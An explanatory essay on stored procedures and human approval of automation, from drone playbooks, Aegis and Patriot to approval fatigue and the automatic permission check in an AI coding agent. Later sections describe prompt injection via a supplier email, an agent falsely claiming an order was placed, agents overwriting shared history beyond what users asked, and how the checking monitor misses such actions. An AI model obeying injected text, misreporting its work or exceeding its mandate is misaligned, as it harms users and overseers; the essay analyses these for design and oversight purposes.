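A drone with a plan to photograph three piers can follow it exactly in fog and return with images that show only grey. If its goal were to find cracks in the piers, it would have to wait, move closer or report failure. But a goal leaves the machine to choose the means, and it may choose some that the operator would have ruled out, so operators often need to combine a goal with prohibitions.

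Priorities suit orders that have to cover situations nobody can list in advance. But priorities alone don't define failure, so the machine isn't required to alert anyone when the best result it can get is bad. If the order also includes a requirement, such as at least one sharp picture of each pier, the operator gets a warning when the result falls short of it.

In one of Miller's systems, commanders set numerical priorities to ration the capacity of a battlefield network. A commander could give every request for weather data an importance of 0.2, but raise it to 0.8 when a reconnaissance task needed the data from a particular satellite for a particular division. The software uses the first rule that fits a request, so the specific rule has to come before the general one or it would never apply.

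Higher-level commanders can set their own ratings and decide how to combine them with those from below. In Miller's example, a junior commander rates a request at 0.9. The next commander rates it at 0.5 and has chosen to replace the junior rating, so the figure drops to 0.5. The most senior commander rates it at 0.7 and has chosen to average the two, so the final figure is 0.6.

### Doctrine statements on Aegis warships

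A play runs when an operator calls it. On US warships with the Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles to defend the ship, the crew can also store orders that take effect as soon as their conditions are met. The Navy calls these orders doctrine statements. Montgomery (2019) explains in *Trust in the Machine* that they are if-then rules about a track, an object the radar is following. The rules test the track's position, speed and direction, whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, and whether it gives a friendly reply to an electronic challenge. A made-up example is "If an air track is heading for the ship at more than 600 knots, below 300 feet, and gives no friendly reply, treat it as hostile."

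Before a deployment, the ship's operators write doctrine statements, some general and some for specific threats, using what they know about the weapons they may face. They should update these statements when the ship moves to a different region. If a track looks hostile, Aegis can work out how to hit it, select a weapon and launch without anyone's help. By long-standing custom, the commanding officer decides whether to use lethal force. A doctrine statement that let Aegis fire would be that officer's decision, made in advance about every object that fits the conditions, so the officer needs to approve the wording as carefully as they would approve a shot.

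Montgomery reports that in practice the Navy puts a person between detection and firing. It writes this human step into the doctrine statements and backs it up with the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed physical switch that can disable the missile launchers. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, likewise describes operators selecting the weapon while the software calculates timing and intercept points.

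The Navy may not be able to keep this arrangement against faster missiles. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, argues that engagements now happen too quickly for an operator to approve each step. He expects operators to use "command by negation", which amounts to a veto. Lockheed Martin has an interest in selling more automation, but Montgomery, a Navy commander, also thinks missile speeds are making human approval dangerously slow.

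Montgomery interviewed operators of Aegis ships and found that they didn't trust the system enough to let it fire by itself. They knew that weather and coastlines can produce false radar contacts, and they didn't fully understand how the doctrine statements interact. For example, one statement might class anything with a friendly reply as friendly, while another classes anything low, fast and inbound as hostile. Each is sensible alone, but a friendly jet returning to its carrier at low altitude satisfies both, so the crew has to know in advance which statement takes precedence.

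### Treating symptoms when the cause is unknown

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the valve appeared to have closed. The operators had learned to recognise a leak by falling pressure and a falling water level, but the pressure fell while the level reading rose, because the water was escaping from the top of the tank where the gauge measured it. They concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

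Emergency procedures at the time were event-based. The crew first diagnosed the accident, such as a leak or a broken steam pipe, and then opened the procedure for it. A wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong procedure, and if two things broke at once, there might be no right procedure.

After Three Mile Island, US regulators had plants rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms. In plants with Westinghouse reactors, the crew checks six safety functions in order of urgency, starting with whether the nuclear reaction has stopped and whether the core has enough cooling. If the core is too hot, they restore cooling at once and can look for the cause afterwards. The plants also kept procedures for specific events, because a crew that knows what has broken can usually fix it faster. But if a safety function deteriorates seriously while the crew is following an event procedure, they leave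 that procedure and deal with the safety function first.

This works because an overheating core needs cooling whatever the cause. The author also has to choose the right symptoms. The crew at Three Mile Island were, in a sense, already responding to a symptom, the high water level, but it was a poor guide to whether water covered the core. Core temperature is a much more direct indicator of the danger.

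Air defence requires diagnosis because a fast object heading for the ship may be a missile or a friendly jet, and the correct response to a missile would kill the jet's pilot. Doctrine statements therefore have to establish what an object is before Aegis acts on it.

The author of a play can script a response to a problem if that response is safe for every plausible cause. If Drone C loses its link at the bridge, it could safely back away and go home whether the cause was the steel tower, interference or a broken antenna. Blurred photographs need a different response for each cause, since a dirty lens calls for cleaning, fog for waiting, and gusts for a faster shutter speed, so INSPECT BRIDGE should send that problem to the operator.

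### Approval and upkeep

Before anyone can call a play, it should have signatures from an engineer who can vouch that the machine will do what the text describes, an operator who has run the play, and whoever will answer for the harm if it goes wrong. For INSPECT BRIDGE, this last person might be the county's head of roads. The operator's signature is easy to skip but often the most useful, because engineers don't always know how conditions such as rain affect the job.

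The signatories need evidence, and most of it has to come from simulation because testing link failures on real drones risks losing them. Each of the three drones can have a low battery, a lost link, both or neither, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, even without varying the wind or the timing. A simulator could run them all overnight and would reveal that if two drones lose their links together, the play above makes both climb to 60 metres and fly home at that height. The author can fix this flaw by giving each drone its own height, such as 50, 60 and 70 metres.

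Orders that can take effect together also need to be tested together. If a ship has 40 doctrine statements, there are 780 pairs that might conflict, and adding one more statement creates another 40. Few crews could check these in their heads, which may partly explain the doubts Montgomery heard. Software can search for pairs of statements that require opposite actions on the same track, and the crew can then decide which should take precedence.

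Once a play is in use, the version on the operator's screen has to match the one on the machine. A drone that missed an update would still climb to 60 metres when the operator expected 70. A simple safeguard is to send the version number with every call and have the machine refuse the call if the versions don't match. The log should record the version too, or investigators won't know which instructions a drone was following.

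Operators will want to change plays in the field, often for good reasons. Miller and colleagues recommend creating new plays in a separate tool or mode from the one used to call existing plays. An operator's change can then stay a draft until the signatories approve it.

A play also needs a date for its next review, and events such as new hardware, an accident or a change at the site should bring the review forward. If the county strings a power line beside the bridge, INSPECT BRIDGE becomes dangerous even though nobody has edited it. When the owner retires a play, they have to delete it from the machines as well as the menu, because an old script or another play might still call it.

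### Instructions for an AI agent

Organisations also write stored procedures for AI agents, often in ordinary text. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with small programs, that the model loads when they seem relevant to a task. The hypothetical purchasing agent from earlier could have one skill for reordering stock and another for paying suppliers.

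A conventional planner checks "no closer than 3 metres" as a numerical limit, whereas a language model interprets the sentence and works out what to do. That helps it cope with an invoice in a layout the procedure's author never saw, but nothing forces it to follow the text. It may skip a step that looks pointless, read an ambiguous phrase in a way the author didn't intend, or lose track of an early instruction during a long task. It can also mistake text it comes across for an order, as when a supplier's email tells it to ignore the spending cap. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Even without an attack, the model may handle the same request differently on two occasions.

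Software outside the model should therefore enforce the limits wherever possible. If the firm wants a person to approve payments to new suppliers, the payment software should hold each payment until someone approves it, whatever the agent has read or decided. Steps that must happen in a fixed order can go into an ordinary program that the agent starts. The written instructions can then cover what needs judgement, such as whether a substitute product is close enough to the one that sold out.

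The firm also needs a way to check whether the machine has failed to carry out a command. A planner returns an error when it finds no plan, but a language model may write that it has placed an order when it hasn't. The firm can have a separate program look for the supplier's confirmation.

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent will follow its instructions, so testers have to repeat the task many times and vary the details. By the rule of three, 300 consecutive runs without a failure would support a failure rate below 1%. Updating the model makes those results weaker evidence, even if the instructions stay the same.

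## What stored procedures gain, and what happens when none fits

Writing, testing and approving a play can take weeks, but there are good reasons to expect it to save enough time and trouble later to justify the work.

The author of a play can plan it without time pressure. For INSPECT BRIDGE, the hypothetical play for photographing a flooded bridge, the author can calculate in advance how much battery a drone needs to get home. Without the play, an operator would have to do that calculation while managing three drones over the river. Engineers can also run a stored procedure hundreds of times in a simulator, which they can't do with an order made up on the spot.

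People who know the procedure can predict what the machine will do. Miller thinks this makes supervision easier, because the supervisor can concentrate on departures from the plan. He compares the supervisor to a senior anaesthetist in charge of several juniors. The senior reviews each plan at the start and hears periodic updates, but juniors interrupt only when something significant has changed.

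A short order also replaces many inputs. Fern, Draper and colleagues give an example in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (2018), a NASA report on an experiment with simulated drones. To fire on a vehicle manually, a participant had to lock one drone's camera onto it, use a second drone's camera to confirm what it was, ready the laser in a menu, switch it on, ready the missile in the menu, and fire. A play called Prosecute Target locked the cameras onto the vehicle and readied both the laser and the missile. The participant then only had to switch on the laser and fire.

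### Capture the flag with simulated robots

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) provided the first experimental evidence for playbooks. Participants led up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against a team of the same size. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays, set each robot's waypoints by hand, or do both.

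In the first of three experiments, participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The playbook interface helped them win more often and finish sooner. In the second, participants did best when they could switch between plays and manual control, although they rated the workload slightly higher.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how general an order could be and in whether one order could go to several robots at once. Participants with four robots did better with the flexible interfaces, but those with eight robots did not. A plausible explanation is that choosing how to give an order takes time, so flexibility helps less when the operator is busier.

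Parasuraman also co-authored a more cautious assessment two years later. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) wrote that the game had partially validated the idea on a relatively simple task. They wanted tests in realistic military scenarios before such an interface was used in battle, and named unbalanced workload and slow switching between tasks as possible problems.

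### Two people sharing a pool of drones

The NASA experiment was closer to real operations. Fern and colleagues recruited six pairs of friends or co-workers. In each pair, one person watched a building entrance in a dense downtown area and the other watched a suburban road. They shared three or five drones, and either person could ask the other to hand one over.

Their most important task was firing on military vehicles that had acquired a gun, followed by tracking other military vehicles, marking civilian ones, and answering chat messages. A correct shot earned 50 points and marking a civilian vehicle earned 5, but firing on the wrong vehicle lost 100.

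Each pair worked in three ways: by hand, with camera aids, and with plays. The camera aids could, for example, point two drones' cameras at the same spot or show which drone had a clear view of it. The three plays were for watching a place, watching a road and preparing to fire.

| Measure | By hand | Camera aids | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fire on an armed vehicle downtown | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
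| Armed vehicles correctly fired on | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 seconds | 32 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Downtown, plays halved the time participants took to fire, but so did the camera aids, which contained no stored procedure. Fern and colleagues think both were faster because they helped participants get the second drone's camera onto the target among tall buildings and other traffic. On the open road, where getting the camera onto the target was easier, the three methods took about the same time. Much of the gain may have come from automating one awkward step, and a designer who can identify such a step might not need a whole play.

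But participants who used the camera aids fired correctly on only about a third of the armed vehicles. Fern and colleagues suggest that participants had to work out when each aid would be useful, whereas each play had an obvious purpose.

The overall scores for plays and manual control, 66% and 62%, did not differ significantly. One method may still be better, because an experiment with 12 people can easily miss a modest difference. The scores also didn't include speed, the clearest advantage of plays. Participants rated their workload at about the middle of the scale with both methods.

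The chat results are harder to interpret. With plays, participants answered fewer messages (55%, against 64% without them) but answered them sooner. Fern and colleagues raise the possibility of tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on the cameras that they neglect the rest of the screen. Each session had only six messages, so the difference amounts to about half a message, but a missed message from headquarters could be an order to stop.

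All 12 participants were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week. None had served in the military or flown an aircraft or a drone. Each session lasted eight minutes, and the researchers had designed the plays for exactly the jobs that came up. The results therefore show how much plays help novices when the plays fit. Professionals who are already fast at manual control might gain less.

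### A dozen vehicles, and an airliner with one pilot

The US Air Force's IMPACT control station is designed for one person to command far more vehicles. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that the station's plays and planning software let one operator effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles while defending a base. In a related evaluation, eight participants each completed four one-hour trials and performed better with IMPACT's displays than with a simpler interface. The evaluation tested the displays as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the plays contributed.

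Engineers have also tried plays in airliner cockpits, aiming to let one pilot do the work of two with help from an autonomous "teammate". Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa asked 20 pilots to evaluate an interface for calling and modifying plays with this software. The pilots preferred the interface for collaborating with the software, and in interviews they stressed the need for human-like communication when making decisions.

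Having real pilots in a study helps, but people's preferences can be a poor guide to their performance. The gamers in the NASA experiment rated the camera aids slightly easier to use than the plays (5.9 versus 5.8 out of 7), but performed much worse with the camera aids.

### When the play doesn't fit

Sooner or later an operator will need something that the playbook's designers didn't foresee. Researchers funded by the US Army called these situations "non-optimal play environments" and classified them. The basic division is between having no play for the job and having only plays that fit it badly.

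Suppose the county's operator sees a driver stranded on the roof of a car beside the bridge. The playbook has no play for keeping a drone nearby with its light on until rescuers arrive. The operator knows this, and can fly a drone there by hand or call someone else.

A poor fit is harder to spot. If the flood has started to wash away the embankment at one end of the bridge, INSPECT BRIDGE will still return sharp photographs of all nine sections and report that the job is complete. The photographs may show nothing wrong, because the play doesn't include the embankment. A play can also fit when the operator calls it but stop fitting ten minutes later, for instance if the river rises over a pier that the drone was about to photograph.

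The researchers suspected that having plays might make people worse at handling such situations. Operators might become complacent and lose skills, as they can with other kinds of automation. They might also see only what they expect to see, or accept a poor play because the system offers it.

In a 2010 experiment, participants supervised three simulated drones at three levels of control, from flying by hand to calling stored plays. They then had to deal manually with an unexpected event that the plays couldn't handle. They responded fastest when they had the full range of controls, including plays, perhaps because the plays had left them with more attention to spare.

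That is encouraging about complacency, at least over a short period, but it's much weaker evidence about lost practice, because manual skills don't have time to fade in a laboratory session. To test whether they fade, researchers would have to compare operators who had relied on plays for months with others who had kept flying by hand.

Software can sometimes detect that a play doesn't fit the situation before the play starts. Miller suggests that if a play would run a drone low on fuel, the system should first warn the pilot that the drone can do the job but may not return, and ask the pilot to confirm. This works for fuel because the software can calculate how much the play will use. Such a check would not have caught the embankment, because nothing in INSPECT BRIDGE refers to it.

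### How many plays to have

A larger playbook leaves fewer gaps, but operators know a small one better. Suppose the county's operator does 500 jobs a year and ten plays cover 90% of them. The operator uses each play 45 times a year on average and does the other 50 jobs by hand. Thirty more plays would cover another 8% of the jobs, leaving only 10 to do by hand, but the operator would use each new play about once every nine months and might not remember how it behaves.

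A longer menu also makes it easier to pick the wrong play. Suppose a job takes five minutes longer by hand than with a play, while calling the wrong play wastes 20 minutes. If the operator makes this mistake in 1% of calls with ten plays and in 4% with forty, the time lost each year is as follows:

| | Ten plays | Forty plays |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for jobs done by hand | 50 × 5 = 250 minutes | 10 × 5 = 50 minutes |
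| Time lost to wrong calls | 4.5 × 20 = 90 minutes | 19.6 × 20 = 392 minutes |
| Total | 340 minutes | 442 minutes |

With these figures, the larger playbook saves time only if the operator picks the wrong play in fewer than about 3% of calls. If a wrong call could damage a drone or hurt someone, the error rate would have to be lower still.

The larger playbook also cuts the operator's manual practice from 50 jobs a year to 10, and those 10 are likely to be the strangest. The county could make up for this by having the operator fly 40 ordinary jobs a year by hand. At five extra minutes each, these would add 200 minutes a year, exactly the time the thirty extra plays save on manual work.

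Fern and colleagues warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit work that changes often. They expect playbooks to be most useful where similar tasks recur, as in bridge inspections. For more varied work, they think it is critical that operators can easily modify plays.

### Adjusting a play

One adjustable play can replace many fixed ones. INSPECT BRIDGE lets the operator choose which of the nine sections need close photographs, so it covers 2⁹ = 512 versions of the job, not counting different orders of the sections. Filling in the details takes time, so a good play has sensible defaults that an operator in a hurry can keep.

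Operators may also need to change a play that is already running. In American football, a quarterback who sees the defence line up in an unexpected way can shout a change of play, called an "audible". In *Human swarm interaction using plays, audibles, and a virtual spokesperson*, Chaffey, Artstein and colleagues (2020) built a version of this into a simulated evacuation of a small town as a wildfire approached. Each of 31 participants gave spoken orders to a virtual agent that controlled ten drones and a rescue vehicle.

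The plays covered watching the fire, searching for residents, warning them, following them and guiding them out. If the operator took one drone off a search to guide somebody, the remaining drones divided the search area again, so the operator didn't have to cancel the search and plan a new one.

A play alone could not get some residents to leave. A man who wouldn't abandon his work and a couple who trusted their preparations would go only if the operator personally persuaded them. The drones could still help by finding these people and opening an audio channel to them.

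In the study by Chaffey and colleagues, two people in a control room listened to the participants, chose the virtual agent's replies and entered the instructions for the drones. The researchers planned to use the recordings to train software to do this. The sessions could show how people naturally phrase a change to a play, but software may misunderstand some of the same words.

### Composing a new play

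An operator can also create a new play by modifying an existing one. Miller's example is a quarterback who calls a Hail Mary, a long pass downfield, but tells the team that he will fake the throw and run with the ball. The team already knows the Hail Mary, so he only has to explain the change.

However, a play composed on the spot hasn't been tested in a simulator, even if all its parts have. Suppose the operator wants to look beneath the bridge and borrows the steps of INSPECT BRIDGE. That play's lost-link climb is safe because the play bans flying under the deck. If the operator removes the ban, an aircraft that loses its link could climb into the deck.

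A reasonable rule is to let operators recombine steps as long as all the original limits still apply. The software should reject a new play that breaks a limit, and the operator can ask the people who approved the original play to consider changing that limit. This rule would stop the flight under the bridge but allow a new play that photographs the embankment from a safe distance, with the same battery reserve and route home.

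### Redirecting the planner

Sometimes the operator only needs a way to give the planning software information it lacks, not a new procedure. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), Cummings, How and colleagues measured how much this can help. Participants supervised a team of two search drones, an armed drone and an uncrewed boat, which together had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

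The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves by auction. Each bid according to how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. When a vehicle had time to spare, it searched for new targets, but its software planned only four waypoints ahead because the computation grew exponentially with distance. It could therefore keep searching nearby while targets moved in a distant corner. A participant who noticed this could add a search there, and the vehicles would rearrange their plans to include it.

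Participants could also test a change before ordering it. They dragged a task onto a panel, and the software tried to fit it into the schedule. If there wasn't enough time or fuel, or if more important tasks had used up the capacity, the task popped back out.

Cummings and colleagues compared people who changed about 30% of the software's plans with an operator who accepted every plan and added no searches. The people who intervened found up to 50% more targets. They did not destroy more hostile ones, and the researchers detected no improvement in tracking, which the software already did well. People helped most in deciding where to look and added little to tasks that required rapid calculation.

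The 50% probably overstates what a typical operator would add. The analysis included only the nine of 31 participants who consistently reviewed new plans when the system prompted them. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, and performed significantly worse. The operator who accepted everything was one person completing 27 trials. The comparison shows how much cooperative operators can contribute, but an organisation that installs such a system will also employ people who ignore the prompts.

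### Taking over by hand

If no play fits and the planner can't help, the operator may have to control the machine directly. The second capture-the-flag experiment supports keeping this option, since participants did best with both plays and manual control. In the NASA experiment, people with no flying experience scored 62% by hand after brief training. But they worked in pairs with at most five drones, and the simulator held airspeed and altitude constant.

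An IMPACT operator with a dozen vehicles could hardly steer them all manually. Manual control is practical at that scale only if the operator can take over one vehicle while the others continue their plays or wait in a safe state. The system also needs to have manual controls, and the F-22 cockpit had none for the Fury.

The log of manual jobs can help the people who write plays decide what to write next. If the log shows the county's operator has flown along the same embankment eight times in one winter, they can base a new play on those eight flights. With only one rescue of a stranded driver to go on, they would know much less about what the next rescue will need.

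## Approving plans and approving single steps

An operator who lets a machine do the work still has to answer its requests for approval. At the flooded bridge, the county's operator approved a plan before takeoff and later approved a second flight for drone B. These requests were useful only if the operator would have noticed a bad proposal. The earlier cost comparison assumed that reviewers notice 80% of bad proposals, but people often notice far fewer. How many they notice depends heavily on what they are asked to approve and how many requests they have already received.

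### Consent in the cockpit

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they generally had a strong preference for automation that acts only with their consent, mainly because it kept them in control. They leaned more towards automation that acts unless they veto it when they were short of time, busy, or doing something less critical.

Consent protects pilots less than this preference suggests. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. The automation could act on a clearance only if the pilot agreed. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the clearance had incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried it out inappropriately.

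The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. These pilots met a conflict in every descent, so pilots on ordinary flights, where conflicts are rare, might be even less ready for one.

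Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all of them. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits already stored for the descent, on the assumption that the aircraft will now land from the other direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. Pilots often don't notice that the limits are gone because they had no reason to check.

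In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Making approval easier can also make it worse. In another simulator study, software loaded each clearance into the aircraft's systems so that pilots didn't have to enter it themselves. The pilots then knew less about what the aircraft was doing. Some accepted a clearance to "descend" to an altitude that was above them, and when the aircraft climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the altitude by hand had presumably given them time to compare it with their own.

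Distrust alone does not make up for this, because a pilot can distrust a system and still not know which of its actions to check. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to poor detection.

A veto adds a problem of timing. An early objection is hard to justify because nothing has gone wrong yet, but an operator who waits until the trouble is obvious has to take over a situation that is already getting worse.

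### Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only with an operator's consent, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, thinks automatic mode is too crude for ordinary aircraft, which are easy to misidentify. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) recounts how the Army came to rely on automatic mode after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

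During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine of them against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F-18 as a ballistic missile.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They ordered units to put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the units to prepare, but a unit in automatic mode would fire as soon as it had a launcher ready. The first launcher to become ready fired,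 and its interceptor homed in on the F-18.

The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight. The director either didn't know what his order would do in that mode or forgot under pressure, and the crews had acted as the Army trained them to.

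The crews also had little basis for rejecting the system's output. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training, which consisted largely of drills, didn't cover this. The prevailing culture was to react quickly and trust the system without question. Hawley argues that a crew that accepts the system's recommendations uncritically isn't in effective control, even if its members have the authority to reject them.

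The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from fully automated engagement. Operators must now explicitly consent to each engagement, so readying a launcher no longer authorises a shot. The feature doesn't give them more time or better evidence. New training teaches crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

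### Permission requests from an AI agent

People who use AI agents can face hundreds of approval requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless, whereas a Patriot operator may wait months for a decision that matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally needed the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Many users stopped reading the requests closely, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue.

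Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these single requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly every request was safe, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested what people do when a request is dangerous.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the command never ran. Anthropic also ran its automatic check on the same commands. The published totals imply these results:

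| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the check caught 937, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Even the testers' early rate was below the 25% that made consent worthwhile in the earlier cost comparison. Requiring both the person and the check to approve each command would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, which hardly justifies taking up a thousand people's attention.

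The test's artificial setup probably lowered the human score. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted somebody's files. The dangerous commands were also obvious, so we can infer little from the test about commands that look ordinary but are wrong for a particular project. A developer who knows the project might spot some of those commands that an automatic check would miss.

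Each session included only one swapped request, which further limits the results. With one answer from each tester, it's impossible to tell whether a few people were reliably careful or everyone was careful occasionally. The decline from 17% to 5% compares people who saw the dangerous command early with different people who saw it late, and those with long sessions may have clicked faster from the start. The test also doesn't show whether people read more carefully after a scare, or how many harmless requests they rejected. It provides strong evidence that people miss obvious dangers in a stream of routine requests, but designers can't assume the 13.6% figure will hold elsewhere.

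Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic benefits commercially when people let its agent run for longer. But the difference was in the same direction as in the experiment.

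Many users had already stopped answering permission requests. About half the users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off. A company that judges its approval system by how carefully people could answer will overlook the users who have turned it off.

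### How an automatic check sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that replaces most approval requests by sorting actions into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead, and so do actions the user has specifically allowed. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later. A separate AI model decides on everything else, including most commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

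The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If the result is to block, the model evaluates the action again with careful reasoning. The quick judgement alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions. The second evaluation reduces this to 0.4%, but lets through some harmful actions that the quick judgement would have stopped.

To measure the misses, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The full check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 89% catch rate in the later experiment doesn't show that the check had improved, because that experiment used clearly dangerous commands rather than an overeager agent's attempts to help.

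In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a developer might tell the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to the code. The agent then overwrites the project's shared history, which makes the change tidier but can destroy other people's work. The developer asked for a clean-up but didn't ask the agent to overwrite the shared history. A person reviewing the command could make the same mistake if they remembered the instruction but didn't think through the command's effects.

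The check uses only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checking model to approve something with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". The checking model did worse on the overreaching actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. A drawback of the design is that if the agent cancels a job by its number, the check can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

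When the system blocks an action, it usually doesn't interrupt the user. It tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way, and the agent can ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If no user is present, it ends the session. In this mode, some actions, such as sending private data outside the company, stay blocked even if the user asks for them.

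The limit on blocks catches an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but not a harmful action that the check approves the first time. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it conceded in its earlier account that the check may be worse than manual approval for someone who reads every request. The check reviews routine commands better than a tired person does, which frees the person to review the few where their knowledge helps.

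### From approving to interrupting

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 study in which Anthropic analysed millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

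Anthropic suggests that new users have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action before it happens, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In the terms used here, they move from consent to something like a veto, with no set period for using it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own account, cautions that the product asked for approval by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who had a bad experience early on may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

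More interruptions don't necessarily mean that experienced users catch more mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study measured how often people stepped in, not how many harmful actions they let pass.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on the hardest tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these pauses and asked for approval before acting in only 11%. Choosing between approaches is often a better use of a person's time, because the answer depends on what they want, which the agent may have no other way to find out.

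### Reviewing the plan

Reviewing a plan is also largely a matter of checking whether it matches what the user wants, which may be why users reject so many plans. A developer who reads that the agent will rewrite the login page can object that they only wanted to change a button. They don't need to spot a dangerous command, and changing the plan at that stage takes almost no work.

The 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people are better at catching danger in plans. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user had in mind. Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in plans as it did in single requests, so nobody knows how many its testers would have caught. A plan can also leave out the information that would show it is dangerous. Olson describes a study of a cockpit flight-planning aid in which pilots often accepted risky routes because the aid did not account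 for where a storm was heading.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers put a lot of effort into planning with their agents. They revised drafts, wrote key pieces of code as examples, and divided the work into small parts that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. One developer found that correcting an agent midway seldom got it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

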